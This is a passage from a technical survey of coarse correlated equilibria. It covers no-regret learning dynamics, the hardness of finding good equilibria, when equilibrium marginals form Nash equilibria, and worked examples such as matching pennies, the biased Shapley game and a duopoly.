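Regret can also become negative, and then the average play is an exact CCE after finitely many rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues show when this happens for two players who use optimistic mirror descent, a family of algorithms that use the last round's payoffs to predict the next ones. In the simplest version, a player keeps a base strategy and does two things in each round.

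1. Shift the base strategy a small step in the direction of last round's payoffs, take the nearest valid strategy, and play it.
2. Once the actual payoffs are known, shift the base strategy in their direction instead, and keep the result for the next round.

For any sufficiently small ε, suppose the players use a learning rate of order ε² and play for a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε. Then either their strategies in some round form an ε-Nash equilibrium, or their average joint play is a strong CCE whose strength is at least some polynomial in ε, or both. The constants depend on the game.

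The reason is a regret bound with a fixed positive term, a positive term for changes in payoffs and a negative term for the player's own movement. If both players barely moved, each would be close to a best response, and they would be near a Nash equilibrium. So as long as they stay away from a Nash equilibrium, they must keep moving, and the negative term grows in size every round. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the two players' total movements are close enough for this term to make both regrets negative in proportion to T. Dividing the regrets by T gives deviation gains that are negative by a fixed amount. In their three-action example, the 1,000 rounds of play that produced a 0.1525-strong CCE gave regrets of about −152 and −161.

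Zero-sum games have no strong CCE, so in these games the players must come near a Nash equilibrium. In other two-player games, the theorem guarantees a stronger CCE the further the players stay from Nash equilibria. The proof does not extend to three or more players, because the link between the players' movements no longer holds. It also requires a smoothness condition that excludes Optimistic Hedge.

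### Every CCE can arise from no-regret play

No-regret play always leads to the set of CCEs, and it isn't confined to a small part of that set. Monnot and Piliouras (2017) show this in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*. Given any CCE with rational probabilities, they construct a no-regret algorithm for each player such that the average play converges to that CCE. Rational probabilities can approximate any other CCE as closely as we like.

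The construction represents the CCE as a list of K action profiles, with each profile appearing in proportion to its probability. The players cycle through the list repeatedly. If any player deviates, the others switch permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm such as Hedge. In the traffic light example, the list has two entries, and the drivers take turns.

Each player's algorithm has no regret against any opponents. While everybody follows the list, each complete pass has the joint distribution of the CCE, so no fixed action would have done better over that pass, and only an unfinished pass can add regret. If anyone departs from the list, the players switch to the ordinary algorithm. The algorithms are contrived, since the players must agree on the list beforehand, but their existence proves that the no-regret property alone does not rule out any CCE.

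Players with low regret can still reach a Nash equilibrium. Monnot and Piliouras also describe algorithms that keep average regret to at most ε against any opponents and converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium when everybody uses them. The players first try every action profile, tell each other their payoffs through coded actions, and compute the equilibrium, which can take exponentially long.

*Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) compares a player with the best sequence of actions that may change a limited number of times. This is a stricter standard than the best fixed action, but the paper finds that every CCE can still emerge. To see why, suppose the players repeat a list of action profiles whose frequencies match the CCE. Between two changes, the comparison is with a fixed action, which cannot gain over a full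 pass through the list and so can gain only from the unfinished passes at either end. If the number of changes grows more slowly than T, the average gain still goes to zero.

The higher standard does matter if the game changes. In an example by Crippa and colleagues, two sellers choose between a high and a low price. The high price is dominant in the first half of a season, and the low price is dominant in the second half, after customers become more sensitive to price. Sellers using a standard no-regret algorithm converge to the high price but fail to converge to the low one after the change.

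### Good CCEs are hard to find in large games

Many games with many players have a short description even though their payoff tables are enormous. A traffic network, for example, can be described by each driver's possible routes and how the delay on each road depends on its traffic. Learning algorithms still find approximate CCEs of such games efficiently, and many classes of these games have efficient algorithms for exact CCEs. But the linear program for finding a good CCE is exponentially larger than the game's description.

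*Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proves that even deciding whether a compactly described game has any CCE with a higher total payoff than its worst CCE is NP-hard. No efficient algorithm can therefore find such a CCE in general unless P = NP.

Their proof starts from a game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any action profile has a total payoff of at least some target V. They give each of the n players an extra action, opting out, and change the payoffs as follows, where V/n ≤ r < V.

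| Who opts out | Payoff of each player who opts out | Payoff of each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1/n of the original total |
| One player | V/n | 0 |
| Two or more | r/n | 0 |

If everybody opts out, the total is r, and a player who opted back in would get 0, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also the worst CCE, because opting out guarantees a player at least r/n.

Suppose some profile of the original game has a total of at least V. Then the profile with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium of the new game, because no player can raise the total by switching to another original action, and opting out alone would give a player only V/n. So the new game has a CCE with a total of at least V, which is more than r.

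Now suppose no profile reaches V. Whenever at least one player opts out, the total is at most r, so a CCE with a higher total must give positive probability to profiles in which nobody opts out. At each of those profiles, a player gets less than V/n and would get V/n by opting out. At all other profiles, opting out is at least as good as what the player is doing. The player would therefore gain by committing to opt out, so no such CCE exists. Deciding whether the new game has a CCE better than its worst one therefore also solves the original problem.

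The result also holds for approximate CCEs, and for games in which the best and worst CCEs are far apart. There is always an optimal CCE that uses only a modest number of action profiles, so the length of the answer is not the obstacle. However, Barman and Ligett give an efficient method for finding approximate CEs with nearly the highest total payoff when each player's payoff depends only on their own action and a short summary of everybody's actions.

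### Markov games

In a Markov game, the players' actions in each state determine their immediate payoffs and the probability of each next state, and later payoffs count for less. A stationary Markov CCE assigns each state one joint distribution over actions, which is used on every visit. No player can gain by switching to a strategy of their own. If the game has only one state, this is an ordinary CCE and is easy to find, but finding one in a game with several states is PPAD-complete, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

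Earlier hardness proofs used turn-based games, where only one player acts in each state. With no simultaneous actions to correlate, every CCE in those games amounts to a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem stays PPAD-complete when one player controls all the movement between states and both affect the payoffs. This holds even with two actions per player and a fixed, small ε, provided that nobody can gain more than ε from any starting state. If the limit applies only on average over starting states, the proof for a fixed ε depends on an unproved hypothesis. The games in this paper can have CCEs that are far from any Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty does not come from every CCE amounting to a Nash equilibrium.

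The difficulty comes from the links between states. Changing the joint distribution in one state changes the value of reaching that state, which changes the players' incentives in every state that leads to it. The equilibrium conditions therefore multiply probabilities in one state by values that depend on probabilities in others, so they are no longer linear in the probabilities. Farina and colleagues explain that the mediator-and-critic proof also fails because of these links, since we cannot apply it to one state at a time.

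The problem becomes tractable again if we drop the requirement of one fixed rule per state and let the joint distributions vary over time. We can then work backwards from a final round, solving an ordinary CCE problem in each state and using the resulting values for the round before. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) gives a learning algorithm for Markov games whose CCE gap shrinks as (log T)/T.

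When one player controls the movement between states, no-regret learning can also efficiently find a CCE that keeps each player's behaviour stationary. The players learn over complete rules for all states, and a mediator makes a single random draw at the start to give each player one of these rules. The shared draw correlates the players' actions across different states and visits, which a separate joint distribution for each state cannot do.

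## When do the players' own strategies in a CCE form a Nash equilibrium?

Players can follow a correlated distribution only while something connects their choices, such as a mediator or the shared history of a repeated game. Without that connection, each player can still draw actions independently from their own marginal σ_i. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) studies this problem for programs that learn a game by playing against copies of themselves. The programs' average play approaches a CCE, but a program that later faces new opponents can use only its own marginal.

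Let π be the product distribution with the same marginals as σ. For the traffic light, the players flip independent coins under π, and its Nash gap is 2.25. So the marginals of a CCE need not form a Nash equilibrium, but in some classes of games they always do.

With two players, the deviation payoff is the same under σ and π, because it depends only on the opponent's marginal. Only the payoff from not deviating changes, so

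δ_i(π) = δ_i(σ) + [u_i(σ) − u_i(π)].

The bracketed term is the value of the correlation to player i. The marginals of a two-player CCE form a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's loss from staying out equals the value of the correlation to that player.

### Two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, whatever the correlation is worth to one player, it costs the other. If we add the formula for both players, the brackets cancel:

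δ_1(π) + δ_2(π) = δ_1(σ) + δ_2(σ).

If σ is an ε-CCE, the right side is at most 2ε. Both terms on the left are nonnegative because π is a product distribution, so each is at most 2ε. The marginals of an ε-CCE therefore form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, and when ε = 0, the marginals of an exact CCE form an exact Nash equilibrium.

Written out in payoffs, both sides equal

max_{b_1} u_1(b_1, σ_2) − min_{b_2} u_1(σ_1, b_2).

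This is the duality gap of the marginals, the most that player 1 could get against σ_2 minus the payoff that σ_1 guarantees. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out that it equals the sum of the two players' largest regrets. The average strategies in a repeated zero-sum game therefore approach equilibrium as fast as the sum of the average regrets shrinks, as *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) also explains.

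*A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* derives the same bound of 2ε differently. It shows that switching from σ to π changes each player's payoff by at most ε. Adding this to the original gain of at most ε gives 2ε.

The factor of 2 is the best possible. Suppose two players play matching pennies, where player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let σ be as follows.

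| | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Heads** | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.5 |
| **Player 1: Tails** | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The coins match 55% of the time, so player 1 expects 0.1 and player 2 expects −0.1. Player 1 could get 0.2 by always playing heads, and player 2 could get 0 with either action. Each could gain 0.1 by deviating alone, so the CCE gap is 0.1. If they play their marginals independently, both expect 0, but player 1 could still get 0.2 by always playing heads, so the Nash gap is 0.2.

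The theorem concerns only the marginals, so the CCE itself may still be correlated, as in rock-paper-scissors without ties. But in a two-player zero-sum game, every exact CCE gives the players the same expected payoffs as a Nash equilibrium, so a mediator cannot make either player better or worse off.

The proof also extends to games that are nearly zero-sum. If the players' payoffs always sum to between −s and s, switching from σ to π can change the expected total by at most 2s, so the marginals of an ε-CCE form a 2(ε + s)-Nash equilibrium. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) proves this bound for the average strategies of players with low regret.

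### Polymatrix games

In a zero-sum game with three or more players, the marginals of a CCE may not form a Nash equilibrium. We can turn the crossing game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who does nothing and receives minus the drivers' total payoff. The drivers' incentives are unchanged, so the traffic light is still a CCE, and its marginals still have a Nash gap of 2.25.

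The theorem extends to zero-sum polymatrix games. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of several others, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always sum to zero. The theorem also holds if they always sum to another constant, since subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs does not affect incentives.

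*Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, gives an example with evaders and inspectors. Each evader picks an exit, and each inspector checks one exit in their own area. An inspector gets one point for each evader whose exit they check, and every other evader gets one point. The players' payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, but the payoffs in a single evader-inspector pair can add up to 0 or 1. Cai and colleagues prove that any zero-sum polymatrix game can be rewritten so that the payoffs in each pair have a constant sum, without changing anyone's total payoff.

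The earlier proof carries over because payoffs add up across opponents. If player i always plays b_i, the expected payoff from the game with player j depends only on σ_j, so correlation among the opponents makes no difference. The formula for δ_i(π) therefore holds for every player. Adding it over all n players cancels the brackets again, which gives

δ_1(π) + … + δ_n(π) = δ_1(σ) + … + δ_n(σ) ≤ nε.

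Each term on the left is at least zero, so the marginals of an ε-CCE form an nε-Nash equilibrium. MacQueen and Wright prove this bound, and Cai and colleagues had earlier proved the exact case with a linear program. MacQueen and Wright also describe every CCE of these games as a product distribution, but in two-player rock-paper-scissors, the uniform distribution over the six outcomes that aren't ties is a CCE and not a product distribution.

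Other properties of two-player zero-sum games do not carry over to the extension. In the two-player case, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player their equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. MacQueen and Wright give a three-player game where this fails. Players 1 and 2 each attack either the other or player 0, who can defend or relax. An attack takes β from the victim if the victim is attacking someone else or is player 0 and relaxing. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out.

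The game has a Nash equilibrium in which player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, player 1 would gain β from player 0 but lose β to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both switch to attacking player 0, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β. Relaxing therefore does not guarantee player 0 the equilibrium payoff of 0, although defending would.

### Games close to polymatrix

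Few games are exactly zero-sum polymatrix, but MacQueen and Wright extend the result to games near that class. Suppose every payoff in a game G is within κ of the corresponding payoff in some zero-sum polymatrix game H, and let σ be an exact CCE of G.

1. A deviation gain is the difference between two expected payoffs, each of which changes by at most κ between G and H. So σ is a 2κ-CCE of H.
2. Its marginals are therefore a 2nκ-Nash equilibrium of H.
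3. Returning to G changes each gain by at most another 2κ, so the marginals are a 2(n + 1)κ-Nash equilibrium of G.

With three players, the bound is 8κ. A linear program finds the smallest κ for a given game, but it requires the full payoff table.

MacQueen and Wright also bound a player's losses against unfamiliar opponents. If H's two-player games are constant-sum and the marginals come within γ of a Nash equilibrium in each one, then changes in the other players' strategies can lower a player's payoff by at most (n − 1)γ + 2κ. In the game of attackers and defenders, γ equals β, and player 0 can lose 2β, which is exactly this bound.

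They tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards, two betting rounds, one private card per player and one public card. They trained strategies from different random starting points with CFR+, a no-regret algorithm for games with many moves. They then fitted a polymatrix game to the payoffs from playing these strategies against each other. On average, κ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004. The resulting bounds on losses were about 2.5 times the largest losses they observed in play between the learned strategies.

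The fit covers only the part of the game that the learned strategies reach, so it does not show that Leduc poker as a whole is nearly polymatrix, but it does offer a reason why learning works better in this game than the general theory guarantees. The marginals from CFR+ always had a Nash gap of at most 0.013, compared with 0.130 in an earlier study that used a similar algorithm. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players develop private conventions, κ and γ were much larger.

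### Strategically zero-sum games

Some two-player games are not zero-sum but give the players the same incentives as a zero-sum game. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's action, doesn't change how that player ranks their own strategies. A game is *strategically zero-sum* if such changes can make it zero-sum. For example, suppose a smuggler and a patrol each choose one of two roads.

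| | Patrol: North | Patrol: South |
|---|---|---|
| **Smuggler: North** | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Smuggler: South** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The patrol gets 1 for any catch, but the smuggler loses more when caught on the north road. The players' payoffs add up to −2 in one cell and 0 in the others. This game belongs to a family that *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) uses to show that a game can have the same best responses as a zero-sum game without being zero-sum itself.

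To see why the theorem on marginals still holds, add the smuggler's payoff to twice the patrol's. The result is −1 if both choose North, 1 if both choose South, and 0 otherwise. We get the same numbers by giving each player −1/2 for North and 1/2 for South and adding the two. The expected value of this sum depends only on how often each player uses each road, so it is the same under σ and π. Hence

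δ_1(π) + 2δ_2(π) = δ_1(σ) + 2δ_2(σ).

If σ is a CCE, the right side is at most zero, so both gains on the left must be zero. In every CCE, the smuggler therefore chooses North half the time and the patrol chooses it a quarter of the time, as in the game's only Nash equilibrium. Other strategically zero-sum games have weights w_1 and w_2 in place of 1 and 2. In those games, player 1's gain under the marginals of an ε-CCE is at most (1 + w_2/w_1)ε, so the guarantee weakens when the weights are very unequal.

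Moulin and Vial introduced strategically zero-sum games in the same 1978 article as the CCE. They proved that these are exactly the games in which correlation cannot improve on a completely mixed Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which every action has positive probability. The crossing game is not strategically zero-sum, because its completely mixed equilibrium gives each driver 0, while the traffic light gives each 1/2.

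They also showed that fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, converges to a Nash equilibrium in these games. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2022), in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, extend this to optimistic learning algorithms and to constant-sum polymatrix games. In both classes, the players' strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium in at least one of the first O(1/ε²) rounds, so they do not have to be averaged over time.

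### The biased Shapley game

Sychrovský and colleagues use a game outside these classes to show how the marginals can fail to form a Nash equilibrium. It is a version of Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game, with a bias η added to both players' payoffs in one cell. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | η, η |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
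| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Without the bias, best responses cycle through the six cells where one player gets 1. The following distribution gives those cells equal probability.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Bottom** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **Total** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each player's expected payoff from committing is 1/2. When η is positive, player 1's best fixed action is Top and player 2's is Right, and each gives an expected payoff of (1 + η)/3. The distribution is therefore a CCE as long as η is at most 1/2.

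Under independent play of the marginals, all nine cells have probability 1/9, and each player expects (3 + η)/9. The deviation payoff is still (1 + η)/3, so for η between 0 and 1/2 the Nash gap is

(1 + η)/3 − (3 + η)/9 = 2η/9.

| | η = 0 | η = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from committing to the CCE | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Payoff from the best fixed action | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Payoff from independent marginals | 1/3 | 7/18 |
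| CCE gap | 0 | 0 |
| Nash gap of the marginals | 0 | 1/9 |

At η = 0 the marginals form a Nash equilibrium because of the game's symmetry. The bias breaks this symmetry. In the only Nash equilibrium for η = 1/2, player 1 plays Top, Middle and Bottom with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and player 2 plays Left, Centre and Right with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The CCE's marginals give every action probability 1/3, so neither player's marginal is an equilibrium strategy, even though the CCE gap is zero.

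### A bound from total correlation

The marginals of a CCE are close to a Nash equilibrium if σ is nearly a product distribution. Sychrovský and colleagues measure the difference between σ and π with the total correlation,

I(σ) = Σ_a σ(a) ln(σ(a)/π(a)),

which is zero exactly when σ = π. They prove that if no payoff is larger than M in absolute value, then

Nash gap(π) ≤ CCE gap(σ) + 2M√(2I(σ)).

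The proof bounds the change in each of the two payoffs in the deviation gain.

1. Pinsker's inequality says that Σ_a |σ(a) − π(a)| is at most √(2I(σ)). Replacing σ with π therefore changes a player's payoff from not deviating by at most M√(2I(σ)).
2. When player i deviates to a fixed action, only the correlation among the other players matters. Leaving player i out cannot increase the total correlation, so the deviation payoff also changes by at most M√(2I(σ)).
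3. In the worst case, the payoff from not deviating falls and the deviation payoff rises. The gain then grows by 2M√(2I(σ)).

With two players, the deviation payoff does not change, so step 2 is unnecessary and the bound falls to CCE gap + M√(2I(σ)). We can often reduce M by subtracting a constant from every payoff.

The bound is loose when the correlation is strong. For the six-cell CCE, the total correlation is ln(3/2), or about 0.41. With η = 1/2 and M = 1, the general bound is about 1.8, which is uninformative because no payoff exceeds 1. Using the two-player version and subtracting 1/2 from every payoff reduces the bound to about 0.45, but the actual Nash gap is 0.11. For an exact CCE, the general bound guarantees a Nash gap of at most 0.01 only if the total correlation is at most 0.0000125.

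Low total correlation is also not necessary for the marginals to form a Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors without ties has the same total correlation as the six-cell CCE, but its marginals are an exact Nash equilibrium. Total correlation depends only on the probabilities, while how far the marginals are from a Nash equilibrium also depends on the payoffs.

In games with many moves, listing every complete strategy is impractical. In three-player Leduc poker, each player has about 10⁴⁷² complete strategies. Sychrovský and colleagues therefore compare how likely each possible ending of the game is under σ and under π. This comparison works for two players, but with three or more it can miss correlation in parts of the game that nobody reaches.

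Suppose player 1 can end the game and get 0, or continue and let players 2 and 3 each show heads or tails. If player 1 continues, they lose 1 if the other two match and gain 1.5 if they differ. Players 2 and 3 always get 0. If player 1 always ends the game, and players 2 and 3 both plan to show heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones, nobody has any regret. The game always ends the same way, so the measured correlation is zero. But the average strategies of players 2 and 3 are fair coins, so player 1 would gain 0.25 on average by continuing against them. The bound as stated for games with many moves therefore fails here, but the bound above still holds for the full distribution over strategies.

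### Training an algorithm to reduce correlation

This bound is a reason to look for a no-regret algorithm whose average play has little correlation. Sychrovský and colleagues start from regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its regret so far and ignores actions with negative regret. A predictive version adds a forecast of the next round's regrets to the regrets so far. They use a neural network to make the forecasts and train it to minimise the total correlation of the average play over the first 32 rounds. Because the forecasts are bounded, regret still grows no faster than √T, so the average play approaches a CCE whatever the network has learned.

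They also tested a "plus" version of most algorithms, which resets negative regrets to zero after each round and updates the players in turn. For the biased Shapley game, they drew 64 values of η between 0 and 1/2 and ran each algorithm for 16,384 rounds. For the two-player experiment, they used Leduc poker but changed the rule for ties so that players get back only a fraction of their bets, which means the game is no longer zero-sum. This fraction varied between 0 and 1/2, and each run lasted 262,144 rounds.

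The table gives the percentage of games in which selected algorithms reached each Nash gap.

| Algorithm | Shapley: 0.01 | Shapley: 0.001 | Shapley: 0.00001 | Leduc: 0.01 | Leduc: 0.001 | Leduc: 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | 78 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret matching, plus | 9 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 100 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive | 100 | 91 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
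| Predictive, plus | 9 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 87 | 16 |
| Trained | 100 | 100 | 14 | 84 | 73 | 73 |
| Trained, plus | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 |

The trained plus version is the only algorithm that reaches the strictest threshold in nearly every game. Hedge is more competitive at looser thresholds. It reaches 0.001 in every Shapley game and does better than the trained version without "plus" at 0.00001.

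The untrained plus versions of regret matching do badly in the Shapley games because their average play approaches the six-cell CCE. The marginals of this CCE have a Nash gap of 2η/9, which is at most 0.01 when η is at most 0.045. These values make up 9% of the range of η, the same as the algorithms' success rate.

These percentages use the lowest Nash gap at any checkpoint in a run (after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on), so an algorithm could have come near a Nash equilibrium and then moved away. In two-player Leduc poker, the trained and untrained algorithms had similar average Nash gaps over all the games, although the trained ones came much closer to a Nash equilibrium at their best checkpoints. Sychrovský and colleagues suspect that training on only 32 rounds did not teach the network to keep correlation low over much longer runs. Someone using the algorithm would need to compute the Nash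 gap at each checkpoint and keep the strategies with the lowest gap.

Sychrovský and colleagues also trained the network on a single game, standard three-player Leduc poker, and ran the algorithms for 65,536 rounds. The trained plus version reached a Nash gap as low as 0.001, and they know of no closer approximation to a Nash equilibrium of this game. The best untrained algorithm, CFR+, reached 0.004. Among the algorithms that update all the players at once instead of in turn, the lowest gaps were 0.012 with training and 0.027 without. However, the untrained algorithms were already fairly close to an equilibrium, as MacQueen and Wright had found.

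The improvement depends on the games used in training. Sychrovský and colleagues trained the networks on Shapley games with η between 0 and 1/2, and neither version converged to a Nash equilibrium when run on games with η between −1 and 0. Both still approach a CCE in those games, because the regret guarantee holds for any bounded forecasts, but nothing guarantees low correlation in a game unlike the training games.

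## What does a CCE allow that a Nash equilibrium does not?

A CCE can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which a Nash equilibrium never uses. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other players do. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give an example in which two players each choose side A or side B, and get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Each side also has a duplicate, A⁻ or B⁻. Playing a duplicate counts as choosing that side but lowers that player's payoff by c. The table gives player 1's payoffs, and player 2's are symmetric.

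| | A | A⁻ | B | B⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A⁻** | 1 − c | 1 − c | −c | −c |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B⁻** | −c | −c | 1 − c | 1 − c |

Suppose a mediator picks (A⁻, A⁻) or (B⁻, B⁻) with probability 1/2 each. A player who commits always matches the other player's side and gets 1 − c. A player who stays out can avoid the penalty by always playing A, but then the sides match only half the time and the expected payoff is 1/2. The deviation gain is c − 1/2, so the distribution is a CCE whenever c is at most 1/2.

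*The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) works through the case c = 1/3, where every fixed deviation lowers the deviator's expected payoff by at least 1/6. The distribution is then a 1/6-strong CCE, so even a strong CCE can include dominated actions.

A CE cannot include strictly dominated actions. A player who hears A⁻ can switch to A and gain c, whatever the other player does. In general, if b_i strictly dominates a_i, every term with positive probability in the CE inequality for switching from a_i to b_i is negative, so the inequality can hold only if the mediator never recommends a_i. If a mixture of actions dominates a_i, averaging the inequalities over that mixture gives the same result. In a CCE, however, a player who deviates to A must play it after both recommendations, and the loss of 1 − c after B⁻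 outweighs the gain of c after A⁻.

The value of coordination limits how much dominated play a CCE can contain. Suppose a_i is always worse than b_i by r. If the device recommended b_i whenever it would have recommended a_i, player i's expected payoff from following it would rise by r × σ_i(a_i), while the payoff from staying out would not change. In a CCE, r × σ_i(a_i) can therefore be at most the amount by which following this improved device beats staying out. In the coordination game, following the improved device gives a payoff of 1 and staying out gives 1/2, so a player can always use duplicates in a CCE if the penalty is at most 1/2.

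*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* has a smaller example, in which player 2 always gets 0 and player 1's payoffs are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

Bottom always gives player 1 a payoff 1 lower than Middle does. In the CCE that *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* describes, the mediator picks (Top, Left) half the time, (Middle, Right) a quarter of the time and (Bottom, Right) a quarter of the time. Player 1 expects 1.25 from committing to follow the mediator and at most 1 from a fixed action. The mediator could even recommend Bottom every time player 2 plays Right, which would lower player 1's expected payoff from committing to exactly 1.

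### Many learning rules abandon dominated actions

Players who use regret matching would not stay at such a CCE, because they do not play actions with negative regret. In the coordination game, A would have earned c more than A⁻ in every round, so the average regret for A⁻ is c lower than for A. The regret for A cannot stay above zero in the long run, so the regret for A⁻ eventually becomes negative and the player stops playing it.

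*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* bounds average regret after T rounds by the range of payoffs times √(m/T), where m is the number of actions. With c = 1/3, this bound is 8/(3√T), which falls to 1/3 at T = 64. A player who starts by giving every action equal probability therefore never uses a duplicate after round 64. Under Hedge, by contrast, the probability of A⁻ relative to A shrinks by the same factor every round, so it approaches zero exponentially but never reaches it.

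Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that players using any of a class of rules similar to regret matching stop playing strictly dominated actions. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* extends this result to actions that become dominated once other dominated actions are removed. It suggests this is one reason regret-based programs have won three-player poker competitions without any guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium. But low regret alone does not rule out dominated actions. Monnot and Piliouras's contrived algorithms, in which players cycle through an agreed list of action profiles, can produce a CCE made up of dominated actions.

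Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) strengthen the definition in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*. They call a two-player CCE *co-undominated* if, for every action a player uses, no alternative does at least as well against all of the actions the other player uses and better against some of them. This excludes the CCE with penalised duplicates. It still permits the rock-paper-scissors CCE without ties, so a co-undominated CCE need not be a CE.

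Kolumbus and Nisan connect this definition to *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below another action's. If two players use mean-based no-regret algorithms and their average play converges, the limit is a co-undominated CCE.

Boone and Mertikopoulos look at the players' strategies in each round instead of their average play. For a family of learning algorithms that includes Hedge, they find that the sets of actions that attract players who start nearby and keep them there are those *closed under better replies*. A set is closed in this sense if, while everybody plays within it, any strategy that would do at least as well for a player is also in the set. The set in which both players play A is closed, but the set in which both use only A⁻ and B⁻ is not, because A does better than A⁻.

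### Higher payoffs than any Nash equilibrium

Excluding dominated actions can leave everybody worse off. In Moulin and Vial's game, Top strictly dominates Bottom for player 1, and Left strictly dominates Centre for player 2. Once we remove Bottom and Centre, Top dominates Middle and Left dominates Right, which leaves only (Top, Left), with a payoff of 3 each. The device that gives each player 4 picks an outcome with a dominated action two-thirds of the time. Players who use the rules that Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study would end up at (Top, Left) instead of the better CCE.

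Coarse correlation can also improve on Nash equilibrium in standard economic models where a CE cannot. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, study a class of symmetric two-player games with quadratic payoffs, which includes models of competing firms and of contributions to a public good. They find that the highest total payoff in a CCE can be achieved by randomizing over only two action profiles.

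A duopoly shows how this works. Suppose two firms choose quantities x and y, and their profits are

x(1 − x − 1.5y) and y(1 − y − 1.5x).

Profits take this form if each unit either firm sells lowers the market price by 1.5 and each unit a firm makes lowers its own average cost by 0.5. In the only Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 2/7 of a unit and earns 4/49, or about 0.082.

Suppose a coin toss selects one firm to produce 1/2 while the other produces nothing. The active firm earns 1/4, so each firm's expected profit is 1/8, which is 53% more than in the Nash equilibrium. A firm that doesn't commit to following the toss faces a rival that produces 1/4 on average. Its best fixed quantity is 5/16, which earns about 0.098, so both firms prefer to commit. No other way of playing gives a higher combined profit.

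The coin toss is not a CE. A firm that hears it should make nothing knows that its rival is making 1/2, and could earn 1/64 by making 1/8. No other device improves on the Nash equilibrium as a CE either, because of the function

P(x, y) = x + y − x² − y² − 1.5xy.

This is a *potential*: when one firm changes its quantity, its profit and P change by the same amount. P is strictly concave, and its only peak is at the Nash quantities. Under any distribution that does not always recommend the Nash quantities, P would rise on average if both firms moved a small step from their recommended quantities toward the Nash quantities. For small steps, this rise is approximately the sum of what each firm would gain by moving alone, so at least one firm gains by moving alone and the distribution is not a CE. This argument fails for a CCE because the size and direction of a firm's step depend on its recommendation,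 and the firm must choose its deviation before hearing that recommendation.

In *Equilibrium Design by Coarse Correlation in Quadratic Games*, Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2020) extend the approach to n players and find that CCEs can lead to much higher public-good provision or pollution abatement than the Nash equilibrium. In other games, a CE is enough to improve on a Nash equilibrium. Rudov and colleagues show that this is true for almost any Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise.

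The advantage of a CCE over a CE has no upper limit. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, show this with the following game, where k is any number above 1.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 0 | −k², 0 | −k², 1 |
| **Bottom** | −k², 0 | 1, 0 | −k², −1 |

Player 1 wants to coordinate on (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Centre), and loses heavily otherwise. Player 2 is indifferent between Left and Centre, but can also play Right, a bet that player 1 will play Top, which wins 1 if correct and loses 1 if not.

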